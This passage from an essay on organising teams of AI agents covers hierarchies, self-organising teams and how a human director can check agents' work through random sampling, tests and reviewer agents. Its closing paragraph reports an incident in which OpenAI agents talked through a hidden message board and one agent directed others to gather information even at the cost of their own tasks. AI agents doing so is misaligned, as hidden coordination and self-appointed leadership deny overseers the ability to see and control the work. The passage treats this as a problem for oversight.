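The third design had a hierarchy. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers finished their tasks without coordinating. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began afresh. In almost a week, this team wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*).

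Cursor's hierarchy mostly sent tasks down. Workers put their finished code straight into the shared repository, where planners could read it, which made summaries passed through several layers much less important. The engineers had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts before code went in, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

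Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle", since too little lets agents conflict and drift, and too much makes the system fragile. It is hard to know how much the hierarchy contributed, because the account is not a controlled comparison and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the harness. A browser that kind of works is also weak evidence that a million lines of code fit together well.

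### Structures for different tasks and stages

The same agents can need different structures for different tasks. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer and colleagues ran ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure scored higher depended on the task, and the difference was as large as 13 points. Google Research likewise found that adding a lead helped a lot with financial analysis but hurt performance elsewhere.

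A team may also need different structures at different stages of one task. Lattimer and colleagues found that agents collaborating on a proof tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin. Their phased system therefore explores alternatives before a team checks any answer. It solved 78% of the hard mathematics problems, compared with 35% for independent agents, but the two arrangements differed in several ways, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the order of the phases.

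The running example also has stages that need different amounts of communication. The four agents writing the code have to agree with one another, but if a lead made the forty agents running variations discuss their results after every run, it would add messages and might push them towards the same explanation of an odd result.

### Agents that organise themselves

If the best structure varies this much, agents might do better to work out their own. Zou describes teams of three that learned how to organise their discussions. The mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. After the team worked on a problem, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes, such as giving one member the job of auditing the others or leaving a member out of one phase. It tested promising changes on other problems. This produced ten strategies from just 15 training problems, and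 the team used them unchanged on new tests.

For each new problem, the team tried all ten strategies, and o3-mini chose among the resulting answers. The scores are averages over five mathematics and physics benchmarks:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% |
| Three rounds of debate | 52.7% |
| Three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies | 56.0% |
| Mixture of Agents (a fixed way of combining answers) | 57.3% |
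| o3-mini playing every role, with a similar token budget | 58.7% |
| Mixed team using the learned strategies | 66.7% |

The mixed team clearly beat the fixed structures, but much of its advantage came from having different models. Three copies of o3-mini did worse than one o3-mini playing every role. On one competition problem, o3-mini found the main idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result, although all three started with wrong answers. A director whose workers are all copies of one model should expect less from this kind of discussion.

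The teams were also less self-organised than the name suggests. One member designed the strategies and picked the final answer, so it was effectively the lead, and the teams' organisation stayed fixed after training. The teams had only three members and used older models, which the researchers chose because stronger ones would have scored too close to the maximum.

The results also give a rough measure of how much is lost at the last step. On the mathematics and physics tests, the ten answers included a correct one for 75.2% of the problems, and the final judge chose a correct answer for about 89% of those. On three tests of knowledge and logic, a different team had a correct answer available for 87.9% of the questions but chose it for only 72.8%, or about 83% of those it could have got right. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and choosing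 an answer is a different task from summarising a report. Still, the 90% per layer in the opening calculation may be optimistic.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) goes further and predicts that fixed roles will mostly disappear. Anthropic's research tool at the time relied on prompts that specified the agents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI compares such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase that users once added to get better answers until training made it unnecessary. It expects developers to train models to decide how many agents to start, how to divide the task and how to settle conflicts, because the agents doing a task know more about it than the person who wrote the prompt in advance. It adds that teams cost more and offer large gains only where the subtasks need little shared context.

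Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, now holds a similar view. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes of having expected that people would have to design agent teams as carefully as companies. But Codex started three agents without being told to when Mollick asked it for ideas for a post, and it started thirteen agents when Mollick sketched three teams in a few sentences. Mollick also cites the Navier–Stokes proof, for which OpenAI's staff imposed very little structure on about 10,000 agents.

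Starting thirteen agents does not show that thirteen was a good number. The self-organised teams in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* were typically slower than a single agent, but they used models from early 2026, and later training may have fixed some of their problems. The 13-point differences that Lattimer and colleagues reported in December suggest structure still matters. Epoch AI is probably right about the direction, since a director has no particular advantage in choosing between three helpers and thirteen, though a director is better placed to know what the result is for and how much it is worth spending.

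### What the director can still see

A director who puts one lead in charge of everything has a span of one and, by Graicunas's formula, only one relationship to manage. But the director then sees the team only through the lead's summaries, and the lead sees much of it only through the workers' reports. Davenport wants to outlaw large swarms because nobody can keep track of what so many agents do. Appointing a lead does not answer this objection, since the lead may not be able to keep track either.

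A poor summary can also make the director's next questions worse. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss who uses reports from below to decide what to ask next. In eight of ten runs, control was high at first and then collapsed suddenly. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, but this depends heavily on how they assume worse questions affect the answers. The collapse did not happen in an earlier version of the model, where the quality of answers fell only in proportion to the quality of the questions. The feedback between poor reports and poor questions is still plausible. A researcher who has never heard that the data set is full of duplicates will not ask the lead which variations the duplicates affected.

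In the running example, a lead could read the reports on all 40 variations and write a summary that takes the researcher ten minutes to read. Checking every result would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Suppose four of the 40 agents misread the paper and reported their results confidently. Nothing in their reports would alert the lead, so the summary would probably include their results.

The researcher can see some of the work directly again by checking eight of the 40 variations in full, which takes 80 minutes. If four of the 40 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them is 61%. If ten are wrong it is 92%, but if only one is wrong it is 20%. The sample has to be random and include the agents' actual files. A lead that chose the examples might pick the ones it understood best, and the researcher could not tell from its summary what it had left out. Unannounced checks may also make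 people work harder, as Calvo and Wellisz assumed, but the main use of checking agents is to find errors.

Tests are better than samples for errors that a program can recognise, because they cover every variation. A script can recompute all 40 error rates and check for training on the test data, and it should send the results directly to the researcher as well as to the lead. Reviewer agents can look for less mechanical errors. Having one reviewer read each of the 40 transcripts would cost $22.40 in total, at about 70,000 tokens per transcript. The reviewers need specific questions, such as whether the worker used the learning rate in the specification. Anthropic warns that an agent told only to check whether work is good will approve it without real scrutiny. Using a different model from the workers' would also help, since copies of the same model are likely to misread the paper in the same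 way.

The director can check the lead by reading the shared record directly. The researcher can pick ten odd results from the table of variations and count how many appear in the summary. If only six do, the lead is passing on much less than 90% of what matters, and the researcher can ask for a longer summary or read the table instead. Workers should also be able to send some questions straight to the director, especially about the project's goal, because a lead that doesn't know the answer may answer anyway.

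The record can also show which agent is really leading. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents communicated through a hidden message board, Zou reports that one agent gave the others hundreds of jobs. It also told some of them to recruit volunteers, who would collect information for the group even if this might make them fail at their own work. Nobody had made it a lead. A director who read only the official lead's summaries would hear about such an agent only if the lead had noticed it and thought it worth mentioning. A program that counts how often each agent assigns work to others could find it without relying on anyone's summary.
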